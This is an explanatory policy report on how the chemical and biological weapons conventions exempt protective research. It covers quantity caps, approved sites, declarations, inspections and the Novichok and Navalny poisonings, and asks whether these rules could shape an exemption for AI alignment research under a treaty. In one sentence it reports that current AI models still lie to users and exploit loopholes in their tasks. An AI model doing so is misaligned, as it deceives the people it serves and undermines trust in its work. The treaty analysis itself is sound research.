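# Protective-purpose exemptions in the chemical and biological weapons conventions as precedent for exempting alignment research under an AI treaty

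## Protective exemptions and the question they raise for AI

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans weapons that use poisons, and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans those that use disease organisms or toxins. Both let their members keep working on defence against these weapons, which the treaties call protective purposes, and it is hard to see how either could have done without this exemption. Developers have to test a gas mask's filter against the gas to know whether it works, and they need a sample of an agent to check that a detector picks it up. Doctors have little reason to trust an antidote that no one has tested against the poison, and vaccine developers usually have to expose an animal to the live organism to find out whether the vaccine protects it. A treaty that banned all laboratory stocks of these agents would have stopped this work too, and members who complied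 would have had to rely on untested equipment against any that cheated.

Defensive work needs much of what an attacker needs. A laboratory that makes a little nerve agent to test masks has the agent, the equipment and people who know how to make more. An outsider cannot tell from the agent itself what it is for. Permission to do defensive research can therefore provide cover for a weapons programme, and some governments have used it that way.

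### Two bans, one inspectorate

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. It did not restrict developing or making them, and states attached reservations that in effect reduced it to a promise not to use them first, as the lawyer Barry de Vries recounts in the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* (2026). Negotiators made progress on a broader ban only in the 1960s, helped by a British proposal to deal with biological weapons separately and by the American decision to renounce them.

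The result was the BWC, signed in April 1972 and in force since 1975. It bars its 189 members from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping biological agents or toxins except for peaceful purposes, which include protection. It also bars them from having weapons or delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. The text does not explicitly ban use, partly because the Geneva Protocol already did, but later conferences of the members agreed that the BWC ban covers use as well.

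The *Chemical Weapons Convention* (CWC) came into force in 1997, about two decades after the biological convention, and has more than 190 members. They set up an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Under Article I, members undertake never to develop, make, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons or help anyone else do so, and to destroy the ones they have. A new member has thirty days to declare its stocks and past production plants. Inspectors then visit the declared weapons and may install monitoring instruments where members store or destroy them.

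The BWC has no counterpart to the OPCW. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. Russia complained to the Security Council about laboratories in Ukraine. De Vries calls its allegations false and notes that such allegations lead to no independent fact-finding. An attempt to add a system of checks collapsed in 2001, when the United States blocked the draft protocol. Members reopened the question in a working group set up in 2022, but de Vries thinks the group is unlikely to produce recommendations before the next Review Conference in 2027.

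### The general purpose criterion

Under both conventions, whether a substance is banned depends on its holder's purpose and on whether its type and quantity fit that purpose, not on a fixed list. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion.

Waterworks keep chlorine in bulk to disinfect drinking water, and armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. A treaty that listed chlorine as a weapon would shut down the waterworks, while one that left it off the list would let armies stock it. Under the CWC, chlorine is lawful at the waterworks but is a chemical weapon when an army holds it to gas people, even if it is still in the supplier's cylinder.

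The wording puts the burden on the holder. Article II of the CWC counts all toxic chemicals, and the ingredients for making them, as chemical weapons unless their holder intends them for a purpose that the treaty does not prohibit. The permitted purposes fall into four groups:

- peaceful ones, such as industry, farming, medicine and research
- protective ones, meaning those "directly related to protection against toxic chemicals and to protection against chemical weapons"
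- military ones that have no connection with chemical weapons and do not depend on poisoning anybody
- law enforcement, including riot control.

Even then the exemption carries a condition. It holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

The condition on the kind and amount of material lets inspectors infer a facility's purpose from what it holds, since they cannot observe intent directly. A few grams of nerve agent at an institute that tests masks fit the stated purpose, but several tonnes do not, whatever explanation the director gives. The inference is strongest where the legitimate need is small and well understood, as it is for nerve agents. It is much weaker for chlorine, because a waterworks has good reason to hold a lot of it.

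The criterion also covers chemicals that have yet to be discovered, because the CWC defines a toxic chemical by its effect on living things, regardless of its origin or how it is made. The treaty's lists of chemicals, called schedules, guide inspections and do not limit the ban. The strictest, Schedule 1, also caps quantities and restricts where a state may make the chemicals. The BWC applies the same criterion without numerical limits. Because both treaties are this broad, somebody has to judge what a laboratory is for, and the laboratory's own government usually knows far more about that than anyone else.

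### Why an AI treaty would need an exemption

Proposals to halt the development of the most capable AI systems for years or decades raise a similar difficulty. Such a system consists largely of numbers called weights, hundreds of billions of them or more. An automated process called training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the system does better on whatever measure the engineers have set. Researchers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, according to an estimate cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

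Scher and colleagues' paper, from the American research organisation the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes a draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft would limit the size of training runs. Scher and colleagues argue that a limit on computing would not be enough by itself, because better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer operations. Historically, the number of operations needed has fallen by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would take 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years. Inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller collections of chips, and eventually home computers. The draft therefore restricts research on algorithms as well.

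Alignment research, a difficult case for an exemption, aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend and to detect when they do not. It is needed because a trained system that misbehaves has no faulty line of code for a programmer to find, as an ordinary program would, and nobody knows how to set its goals by editing its weights. Developers have tried to train current models not to lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks, but the models still do both.

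Scher and colleagues do not want the halt to be permanent. Their suggested conditions for lifting it include a years-long record of solving problems in the alignment field and settled agreement that the field's methods would work on superintelligent systems. These conditions can be met only if alignment research continues during the halt and succeeds. If a treaty stopped this research too, governments would have to choose between keeping the ban permanently and abandoning it with the problem unsolved.

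Some alignment research, however, has capability effects, meaning that it increases what AI systems can do or makes them cheaper to build. A method that gets a model to do what its user meant, rather than something close to it, also makes the model more useful. Finding out how a network arrives at its answers could show someone how to design a better one. The size of these effects is disputed and surely varies from one line of work to the next, but it is unlikely to be zero in every case.

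Alignment research has a rough equivalent of the mask problem. Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in very capable systems. If they are right, researchers may eventually want a dangerous system in the laboratory to learn how to make such systems safe. The same paper also objects to relying on AI to do the alignment research, because early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and better ones carry a greater risk of being misaligned.

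### What a precedent can offer

Scher and colleagues expect governments to draw on their experience of restricting research in fields such as nuclear and chemical weapons. For an alignment exemption, the two conventions offer wording that negotiators have already accepted and working institutions, from yearly declarations to inspectors with a right of entry. They also offer a record of how exemptions have been abused, which may be the most valuable part. A good lawyer can draft a definition without precedents, but it is much harder to predict how officials will stretch it once they have a secret programme to protect.

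These precedents cannot prove that an exemption for alignment research would work. The type-and-quantity test requires a quantity, and a research idea does not have one. Computing power can stand in for quantity in large experiments, but an alignment experiment and a capability experiment may use the same chips for the same number of hours.

Alignment research also differs from protective research in what it produces. A better way of training a model to follow instructions could itself be the kind of algorithm that the treaty restricts, whereas a better mask does not make nerve agent any deadlier. A better mask might make an army readier to use the agent because its own soldiers would be safer, which is a real but indirect risk. The ban on chemical weapons is not meant to end once masks improve. An overly narrow exemption in the CWC would leave its members with worse protective equipment,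 while one in an AI treaty might leave its members with no safe way to end the treaty.

The historical record contains only the programmes that came to light, through defectors, leaks or a change of government, so it can show how abuse happens but not how often. Comparing the CWC, which has inspections, with the BWC, which has none, also does not isolate the effect of inspections, because the weapons themselves differ. Organisms multiply, so an inspector would learn less from a small stock of bacteria than from a small stock of nerve agent.

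### The setting in late 2026

The question matters now because people inside the AI companies want a slowdown. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. He would spend some of the extra time on alignment research, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, so his plan, though milder than MIRI's halt, depends on the same research.

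In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei still rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead outlines a law to slow development. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replied the next day, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants a pause now and then an international deal, and cites MIRI's draft as one model for the deal.

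One of Amodei's proposals, as Lifland quotes it, already contains a purpose test. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that Anthropic itself will begin with 14 days. Somebody would have to decide whether a given piece of alignment work done with the new model during the restricted period counts as enhancing capabilities.

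Any treaty would depend on the United States and China, and the signs are mixed. In September the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Donald Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had at least agreed that humans should always have a part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but this falls well short of restricting research.

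## Schedule 1 chemicals: protective research under a cap and inspection

The CWC regulates defensive research most closely when it involves Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents, mustards, two natural toxins and some ingredients for making chemical weapons. A government may make nerve agent for a protective purpose such as testing masks, but it must stay below a national limit, use approved sites and report the amounts to the OPCW, which sends inspectors. The rules are in Article II and in Part VI of the Verification Annex, which has the same legal force as the articles.

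### What counts as a protective purpose

Article II(9)(b) defines protective purposes as those "directly related" to protection against toxic chemicals or chemical weapons, so they include a fire brigade's preparations for a leak at a chemical works. The word "directly" excludes research only distantly related to defence, but the treaty doesn't list which experiments qualify. Testing a filter against a known nerve agent clearly qualifies. Making a new agent to find out whether an enemy could make it is harder to judge, because the result would help defenders prepare but would also be a new poison.

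The American government reads "protective purposes" in Part VI narrowly. In the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, it takes the term to mean "determining the adequacy of defense equipment and measures". On this reading, a laboratory may hold nerve agent to test whether a mask, a detector or a decontamination drill works, but it would struggle to justify a new agent that no enemy is known to have. The commentary also accepts training that gives soldiers confidence in their equipment. Other members of the convention may read the term more broadly.

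The limits apply to the chemicals, not to protective equipment. Article X confirms every member's right to research, develop, make, acquire and use means of protection, and sets no limit on the amount. A country can therefore run a large defence programme with little or no nerve agent.

### Four conditions and a one-tonne limit

Part VI, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* prints in full, lets a member make, acquire, keep, transfer or use Schedule 1 chemicals only if it meets four conditions together:

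- It applies the chemicals to research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.
- Their types and quantities are "strictly limited to those which can be justified for such purposes".
- It never holds more than one tonne of them in total.
- It acquires no more than one tonne of them in any year.

This list of purposes is shorter than the one in Article II, and the quantity test is stricter. For most toxic chemicals, the amount need only be consistent with a lawful purpose, but a government with Schedule 1 chemicals must be able to justify the amount it holds.

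The one-tonne limits on stock and on yearly acquisition each close a gap that the other would leave. If only stock were limited, a state could make agent all year round, as long as it used the agent up, and so keep a production line and its crew in constant practice. It could stockpile ten tonnes in a decade if only yearly acquisition were limited.

The tonne is a national total for all Schedule 1 chemicals together, so a country with 800 kilograms of mustard can hold only 200 kilograms of nerve agent. Anything held by universities and drug companies counts toward the total. The yearly limit covers new production, imports and anything a state withdraws from its old weapon stocks. A member may not make or keep these chemicals outside the territory of the treaty's members, so it cannot escape the limit by moving the work to a non-member country.

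The treaty also uses a one-tonne threshold to help separate lawful plants from weapons factories. Members had to declare the factories that had made Schedule 1 chemicals or filled weapons with them since 1946, and then destroy or convert them. This duty does not cover plants able to make less than a tonne a year, or the one small plant each member may run under the treaty. A converted factory may not handle Schedule 1 chemicals, so a government cannot keep an old nerve-agent factory by renaming it a defence laboratory. In its annual report for 2024, the OPCW (2025) counts 97 declared factories in fourteen states, of which 74 had been destroyed and 23 converted by the end of 2023.

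### Where a state may make the chemicals

Part VI concentrates production at a single small-scale facility, which the government must approve. According to the American commentary, approval means owning or licensing the facility in a way that ensures government control. A member may use other sites only within tighter limits.

| Site | Number per country | Limit on production | Purposes | OPCW checks |
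|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | One | The national limit of one tonne a year | Research, medical, pharmaceutical, protective | Yes |
| Other protective facility | One | 10 kg a year | Protective | Yes |
| Research, medical or pharmaceutical facility | No fixed number | More than 100 g and up to 10 kg a year each | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Yes |
| Small laboratory | No fixed number | Less than 100 g a year each | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | No |

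Part VI also restricts the equipment at the single small-scale facility. No reaction vessel may be larger than 100 litres, and the combined volume of all vessels larger than five litres may not exceed 500 litres. The production lines may not be set up to run continuously, so the chemists have to work in batches.

According to the American commentary, these limits make large-scale production difficult and so give other members more confidence that the plant serves only permitted purposes. They are also easy to check, because an inspector can measure a vessel in a few minutes without relying on anyone's account of what it is for. A state that wanted to produce enough to supply an army would need bigger equipment, which inspectors would notice even if the plant's documents were all in order.

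### Why small laboratories may not make agents for defence

Part VI lets small laboratories make less than 100 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical a year without anyone telling the OPCW, if the work is for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes "but not for protective purposes". A university chemist may therefore make the chemical to study how it acts on the body, but making ten grams of it to test a gas detector would break the treaty.

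The exclusion of protective work looks odd, since defence is one of the purposes the treaty allows. The American commentary repeats the rule without giving a reason. It does explain that small laboratories are exempt from routine inspection because checking such small amounts would not be feasible, and it notes that they remain open to a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit that one member can request against another.

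Other provisions of Part VI suggest that the negotiators trusted defence work less than medicine. A country may have any number of medical sites making up to ten kilograms a year, but only one such site for defence. It must specifically identify that site as protective and report the methods used to make the chemicals there, a detail not required for medical sites of the same size. An obvious reason for the distrust is that an army, unlike a hospital, might use a stock of nerve agent as a weapon.

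The inspection workload may also have mattered. Many universities, hospitals and drug companies need a few grams, and inspecting all of them would overwhelm a small inspectorate. Defence laboratories are few and already under government control, so declaring them takes little work. Both explanations are inferences from the text, and both may be right.

A university can still help with defence under this rule by getting its ten grams from the single small-scale facility, which must report the amount, recipient and purpose of every shipment. A compliant country therefore declares all the Schedule 1 chemicals it makes for defence, but possibly not all of those it makes for medicine. The CWC does not exempt small defensive projects from oversight, which weakens it as a precedent for leaving small alignment projects alone.

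### Declarations, transfers and national reports

At least 180 days before a new single small-scale facility starts work, its government must send the OPCW the exact location, a technical description, diagrams and a list of equipment. It must give the same notice before changing any of this. The government must also sign an agreement with the OPCW on how the site will be inspected.

Each declared site requires two declarations a year. The first, due at least 90 days before the year begins, forecasts how much of each chemical the site will make and for what purpose. The second, due within 90 days after the year ends, reports the site's actual activity. For the single small-scale facility, it gives the amount of each chemical made, the method and the listed ingredients that went into it. It also gives the amount of each chemical used and why, the shipments in and out, the largest amount stored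 at any time and the amount left over.

An inspector can use these figures to check that the stock at the start of the year, plus production and deliveries, minus use and shipments, equals the stock at the end. A shortfall suggests that some agent has gone elsewhere. Because the forecast puts a government's purpose in writing beforehand, the government will find it harder to invent a better one when inspectors ask about an unusual batch.

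Most members meet the deadlines. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 24 states that sent forecasts for 2026. Finland, Serbia and Belgium sent theirs between eleven days and five weeks late, but all three arrived before the year began. In the previous round, 21 of 24 states were on time (OPCW, 2024).

The 2026 list shows which governments say they run a production site for Schedule 1 chemicals. It includes China, France, India, Iran, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Russia are not on it, although both filed declarations on transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals for 2024. A state missing from the list may still handle the chemicals or may have an undeclared site.

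A member may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to another member and only for the four permitted purposes, and the recipient may not pass them on to a third country. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before the transfer and declare it again after the end of the year.

The members soon found the 30-day wait too long for saxitoxin, a Schedule 1 poison that builds up in shellfish and that laboratories need in tiny amounts for medical tests. They added paragraph 5bis, which the OPCW text of the treaty dates to 31 October 1999, with a correction in March 2000. If five milligrams or less is sent for medical or diagnostic purposes, the two governments need only give notice by the time of the transfer. A laboratory that orders the same amount for protective research still has to wait 30 days.

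Reporting by both sides works well at this scale. The OPCW annual report lists 29 transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals that members declared for 2023, and the sender and recipient both declared 28 of them. The less dangerous chemicals on Schedules 2 and 3 are transferred in far greater volume, and the two governments' figures disagreed for 567 of the 807 transfers of these chemicals large enough to need declaring.

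Article X separately requires each member to send the OPCW yearly information about its whole national protective programme, including work on equipment, training or treatment that uses no Schedule 1 chemicals. Article X provides for no inspections to check these reports. They may reassure other members about a programme's size and direction, but a government can leave out a project it wants to hide.

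### One country's year

An invented country, Varnia, shows how the limits apply together. In 2026 its defence ministry runs its single small-scale facility, here called the state plant, and a smaller laboratory that develops detectors. A cancer institute studies a nitrogen mustard, a Schedule 1 chemical that is also an old chemotherapy drug. Two universities each make 80 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals for basic research. The amounts below are in kilograms.

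| Site | Stock on 1 January | Made | Received | Used | Sent out | Stock on 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State plant | 15 | 60 | 0 | 50 | 5 | 20 |
| Detector laboratory | 0 | 8 | 6 | 11 | 0 | 3 |
| Cancer institute | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two universities together | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

Varnia tells the OPCW by 2 October 2025 what the state plant, the detector laboratory and the cancer institute intend to make in 2026. The detector laboratory receives five kilograms from the state plant and, on 1 June, one kilogram from a neighbouring country. Both governments notify the OPCW of the import by 2 May. Varnia reports on the whole year by 31 March 2027.

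Varnia acquired 72.16 kilograms, 71.16 from production at home and one from abroad. The five kilograms that moved between its own sites do not count again. Even if nobody had used any of the agent, Varnia would have held about 87 kilograms at most, so it cannot have broken the one-tonne limit on stock. The OPCW learns of everything except the universities' 160 grams.

Varnia could break the rules while staying far below the one-tonne cap. If the detector laboratory made twelve kilograms instead of eight, it would exceed its own limit, and the ministry would have to move the extra work to the state plant. Splitting the twelve kilograms between two army laboratories would also break the rules, because Varnia may have only one protective site besides the state plant. So would having a university make 20 grams under an army contract to test a detector.

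### What inspectors check and what they have found

OPCW inspectors give at least 24 hours' notice before they arrive in a country to visit a Schedule 1 site, according to the UK government's guide for British firms, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Sites that handle Schedule 2 chemicals get 48 hours' notice, and other chemical plants get 120. Schedule 1 inspections have no time limit, whereas inspectors may spend up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 site and up to 24 hours at other plants. The treaty also allows the OPCW to leave monitoring instruments at Schedule 1 sites.

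The inspectors' stated task varies with the type of site. At the sites with a ten-kilogram limit, they check that the operators make no undeclared Schedule 1 chemical and divert none to other uses, and that the quantities are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose". At the single small-scale facility, Part VI requires them to verify that the declared quantities are correct and that the total stays within one tonne, but does not require them to compare the quantities with the need.

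This matters because the largest amounts are at the single small-scale facility. If Varnia's state plant made 900 kilograms of nerve agent and declared all of it, the inspectors could confirm the figure and verify that it was below the one-tonne cap. Varnia would still have a duty to justify the amount, and other governments could question whether testing masks required that much, but the plant would have passed the numerical check. A computing allowance for alignment research could have the same weakness, since an inspector could confirm that a laboratory had stayed within it without learning whether the research needed that much.

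According to the OPCW report, 24 states had only 28 Schedule 1 facilities between them at the end of 2024, all open to inspection. Inspectors visited eleven of them that year, or 39 per cent. At that rate they would visit each site about once every two and a half years, which agrees with the British government's experience of a visit every two to three years. The actual intervals vary because the OPCW chooses sites according to risk.

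The eleven Schedule 1 visits took 229 inspector days, an average of about 21 per visit, compared with 18 at Schedule 2 sites and eight at ordinary chemical plants. Inspectors also visited a larger share of Schedule 1 sites than of any other kind. In 2024 they reached 18 per cent of the eligible Schedule 2 sites and 3 per cent of the ordinary plants.

The OPCW publishes combined findings for its 200 industrial inspections in 2024, so outsiders cannot tell what inspectors found at Schedule 1 sites. The inspectors recorded no "uncertainties", the findings that oblige the OPCW's Director-General to ask a government for clarification. Eleven inspections left issues that needed further attention, but these were not necessarily the eleven inspections of Schedule 1 sites. In 108 cases the inspectors recommended that the government add information to its declarations. They took and analysed samples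 in only six inspections.

The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), written after members had added chemicals to Schedule 1, describes how inspectors handle undeclared work with those chemicals. If a site should already have reported the work for the previous year, inspectors record an "issue requiring further attention" and ask the government to amend its declaration. The file stays open until the amendment arrives. If the work is missing only from the forecast for the current year, they make a milder note and ask the government to declare it. At least at first, the OPCW treats an omission at a declared site as a mistake to correct. This is sensible when most omissions are clerical, but it also gives a government that has hidden something an easy way to explain it.

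The clean 2024 record is therefore only modest evidence that members respect the protective exemption. It suggests that declared sites do roughly what their governments say they do. A government that wanted to make a weapon in secret would be unwise to do it at the one plant where it expects inspectors, and these visits reveal little about undeclared sites.

The OPCW also inspects less than it used to. It carried out 241 industrial inspections a year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to about 80 a year in 2020 and 2021 and had recovered to only 200 by 2024. The UK government supported a return to 241 in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026). Because the OPCW already gives Schedule 1 sites priority, most of the extra visits would probably go to ordinary chemical plants.

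### The cap and the Cold War stockpiles

The one-tonne cap is many times Varnia's 72 kilograms but a tiny fraction of what armies used to hold. Eight states declared chemical weapons under the CWC, including 70,494 tonnes in Category 1, the class based on Schedule 1 chemicals. Russia and the United States held most of that tonnage. The United States had destroyed the last of these declared stocks by July 2023.

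If all 193 members held the full tonne that the treaty allows each of them, their combined 193 tonnes would be less than 0.3 per cent of that total. A state that wanted even 1,000 tonnes could not lawfully build them up, however slowly, because the treaty limits its total stock to one tonne. It would have to build a secret factory or openly break the treaty. The cap rules out the sort of arsenal that armies prepared for a long war, without requiring anyone to prove what a government intended.

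The possessor states seem to have needed only small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted work. According to the OPCW report, they withdrew 2.913 tonnes from their weapon stocks for this work between 1997, when the treaty came into force, and 2023. This understates their use, because they could also make fresh agent, but the average was only slightly more than a tenth of a tonne a year for all of them together. A much lower cap might therefore have left enough for defence.

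The drawback of the negotiators' generous round number is that a tonne of nerve agent is far more than a terrorist attack would take, and a poisoning takes only a trace. The cap also doesn't limit knowledge. After some years of lawful work at its single small-scale facility, a country has experienced chemists and a proven production method, which it could use in a larger plant if it decided to leave the treaty.

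## Novichok and aerosolised sedatives: gaps in the chemical exemption

The cap, the approved sites and the yearly declarations apply only to chemicals that members have put on Schedule 1. In March 2018 a nerve agent that was not on the list poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England. The agent was a Novichok, one of a family that Soviet chemists developed late in the Cold War. Skripal survived, but a British woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died from the same poison.

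A public inquiry into her death reported in December 2025 that Vladimir Putin had personally ordered the operation. Britain responded by sanctioning Russia's entire military intelligence agency, a step announced in the UK government's *UK cracks down on Russian intelligence agency authorised by Putin*. Russia denies involvement.

### A banned poison that nobody had to declare

The attack violated the CWC even though the poison was not on any schedule, because the general purpose criterion also covers unlisted chemicals. Member states restated this in the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021). A government that kept Novichok as a weapon had to declare and destroy it, just as it would a listed agent.

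The list matters most for laboratories that claim a lawful purpose. Suppose that in 2019 the army of Varnia, the fictional country used earlier, wanted Novichok to test its detectors. Its detector laboratory could have made 12 kilograms, because the 10-kilogram limit did not apply. A second army laboratory could have made more, and a university could have made 20 grams under contract. None of it would have counted toward the one-tonne cap or appeared in a Schedule 1 declaration.

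Varnia would still have had to keep the type and quantity of its chemicals consistent with its purpose, but other members were unlikely to question work they had never heard of.

### The 2019 amendments

Under the treaty's guidelines for Schedule 1, the grounds members should consider for adding a chemical include that somebody has developed or used it as a weapon, or that its structure closely resembles that of a listed chemical and it probably has comparable properties. The guidelines are reprinted in *Annexure on Chemicals*, from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC). Members can therefore list an agent before anyone uses it, but they added the Novichoks only after an attack. The Arms Control Association's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020) attributes the additions to the Skripal case.

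Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed one change to the schedule, and Russia proposed others. Members approved additions from both sides on 27 November 2019. Russia could support a longer list while denying that it had used the agents, because listing a chemical does not imply that any state has used it. The additions, which the Arms Control Association counts as four Novichok entries, took effect on 7 June 2020, more than two years after the Salisbury attack.

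Listing Novichok mainly affected defence laboratories, which now came under the quantity cap, the site rules and inspection. The Arms Control Association thinks listing goes further than the general ban because it obliges members to declare and destroy the specific agents, but members already had to destroy any Novichok held as a weapon.

The OPCW guidance on the change covered governments already working with the new chemicals. If this work was under way at an undeclared laboratory and would continue into 2021, the government had to declare the laboratory by 2 October 2020. The government's first report on past activity, due by 31 March 2021, had to cover activity only from 7 June 2020. Inspectors who came across the work before that report was due would note it "without legal implications at this stage".

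The OPCW therefore required laboratories to declare existing defensive work with Novichoks from June 2020 on, and did not ask them to account for earlier years. This was fair to laboratories that had broken no declaration rule, but it meant the new declarations would never show how much Novichok governments had made for testing before then, or where.

A treaty that restricted AI research by listing forbidden training methods would suffer more from delay. If algorithms kept improving at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the computing needed for a given result would fall about twelvefold during an update as slow as this one. Publishing the list would also help developers outside the treaty by showing them which algorithms to try, just as a would-be poisoner can learn from Schedule 1 which molecules are worth making.

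### The agent used on Navalny

On 20 August 2020, less than eleven weeks after the new entries took effect, the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Tomsk to Moscow. Doctors treated him in Omsk and then at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Germany asked the OPCW for technical help, and on 6 September an OPCW team watched hospital staff take samples of his blood and urine. The OPCW sent the samples to two laboratories it had approved for such analysis.

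The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2020) describes traces in Navalny's body of a cholinesterase inhibitor, a poison that blocks an enzyme the nervous system needs to control muscles. The traces resembled those of chemicals in two of the entries added to the treaty's lists in 2019, but the poison itself was not listed. Jacques Maire, in a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, counted five separate tests that had found a substance related to the listed Novichoks.

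The poisoner may have chosen this agent because it was not on the list, or may have had an old supply. Either way, members had just added Novichoks to the schedule, and the next known attack used one not covered by the new entries. Using it was still illegal under the general ban, but a laboratory making it for defence had no Schedule 1 duties.

Listing an agent removes an innocent explanation for having it. If inspectors find a listed Novichok at an undeclared defence laboratory, the laboratory is in breach even if it was testing masks, whereas if the agent is unlisted, they have to work out what the laboratory wanted it for. A longer list would probably not have saved Navalny, since a government planning a murder would be unlikely to declare the poison.

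Russia rejected the findings. According to Sputnik (2020), its foreign ministry called the affair a "pre-planned conspiracy scenario", suggested that the two laboratories had links to Western militaries and noted that the substance was not on the list. Forty-five members put formal questions to Russia, which sent its own to Germany, France, Sweden and the United Kingdom. France had refused a Russian request for help with an investigation. It said Russia was responsible for investigating a crime on its own territory against its own citizen, according to Meduza's *Germany, UK, France, and Sweden reply to Russia’s questions about Navalny’s poisoning* (2021). At the members' conference that year, Britain complained that Russia was attacking other states instead of answering, in a statement quoted in The Trench's *OPCW* report on the meeting.

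The OPCW could not settle the argument. Its members had voted in June 2018 to let its investigators indicate who was responsible for chemical attacks, as CBW Events recounts, but Germany had limited this mission to collecting medical samples. The mission therefore identified a type of poison but not who had used it.

### A second unlisted poison

Navalny returned to Russia, was jailed, and died in an Arctic penal colony in February 2024. Two years later, five European governments announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin found in South American poison dart frogs. In the *Joint Statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and The Netherlands* (2026), issued by the British foreign ministry (FCDO), they called poisoning "highly likely" to have caused his death and accused Russia of breaking both the CWC and the BWC. European scientists suspect the toxin was made in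 a laboratory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia poisoned Alexei Navalny with lethal frog toxin, European nations say* (2026).

The Russian authorities maintain that Navalny died of natural causes. Vladimir Tarabrin, Russia's envoy to the OPCW, suggested that someone in the West had added synthetic epibatidine to the samples. TASS's *Russia's permanent OPCW rep suggests West falsified Navalny results* reported his complaint that the five governments had not explained how they got the samples.

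Tarabrin also argued that the OPCW had no business discussing epibatidine because toxins belong under the BWC, according to Meduza's *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note* (2026). Barry de Vries disagrees in the Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026). He writes that a toxin made by a living thing is still a toxic chemical, so the OPCW can investigate it even though the BWC also covers it. He adds that the CWC's lists leave out many toxins, which are therefore not subject to routine declaration and inspection. Epibatidine is not one of the two natural toxins on Schedule 1.

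In March 2026 the five governments formally asked Russia for clarification under Article IX of the CWC. Russia replied, and the OPCW passed the reply to its Executive Council (OPCW, *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation*, 2026). *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski, Deputy Permanent Representative of Germany* (2026) had already treated the death as evidence of a second undeclared Russian weapons programme, alongside the one for Novichok. That is a lot to infer from one death, which would show only that somebody had a small amount of the toxin.

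Britain and the European Union have since pointed to Russian research. In July 2026 Britain sanctioned two Russian institutes and seven people. One of the seven had co-written a paper on tests of epibatidine that focused on its toxic qualities, according to the UK government's *UK sanctions Russians developing chemical weapons used to kill Alexei Navalny*. The EU sanctioned six people, including four employees of one of the institutes who had published papers on making the toxin, according to The Insider's *EU sanctions six Russians over their role in poisoning of Alexei Navalny*.

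A laboratory working on a detector or an antidote might publish similar papers. The two governing bodies judged the purpose of the research partly by who did it and by the poison they believe killed Navalny. Publishing research is therefore weak evidence that it is defensive, and publishing an alignment paper would likewise be weak evidence of a protective purpose if its method also made models more capable.

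### Law enforcement and the Moscow theatre siege

The Novichok cases exposed a gap in the list, but the dispute over sedatives came from the wording of a permitted purpose. In October 2002 Chechen gunmen took the audience of a Moscow theatre hostage. Russian forces released an aerosolised sedative into the building and then stormed it. The siege left 129 hostages dead, according to a US State Department statement reported in Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*.

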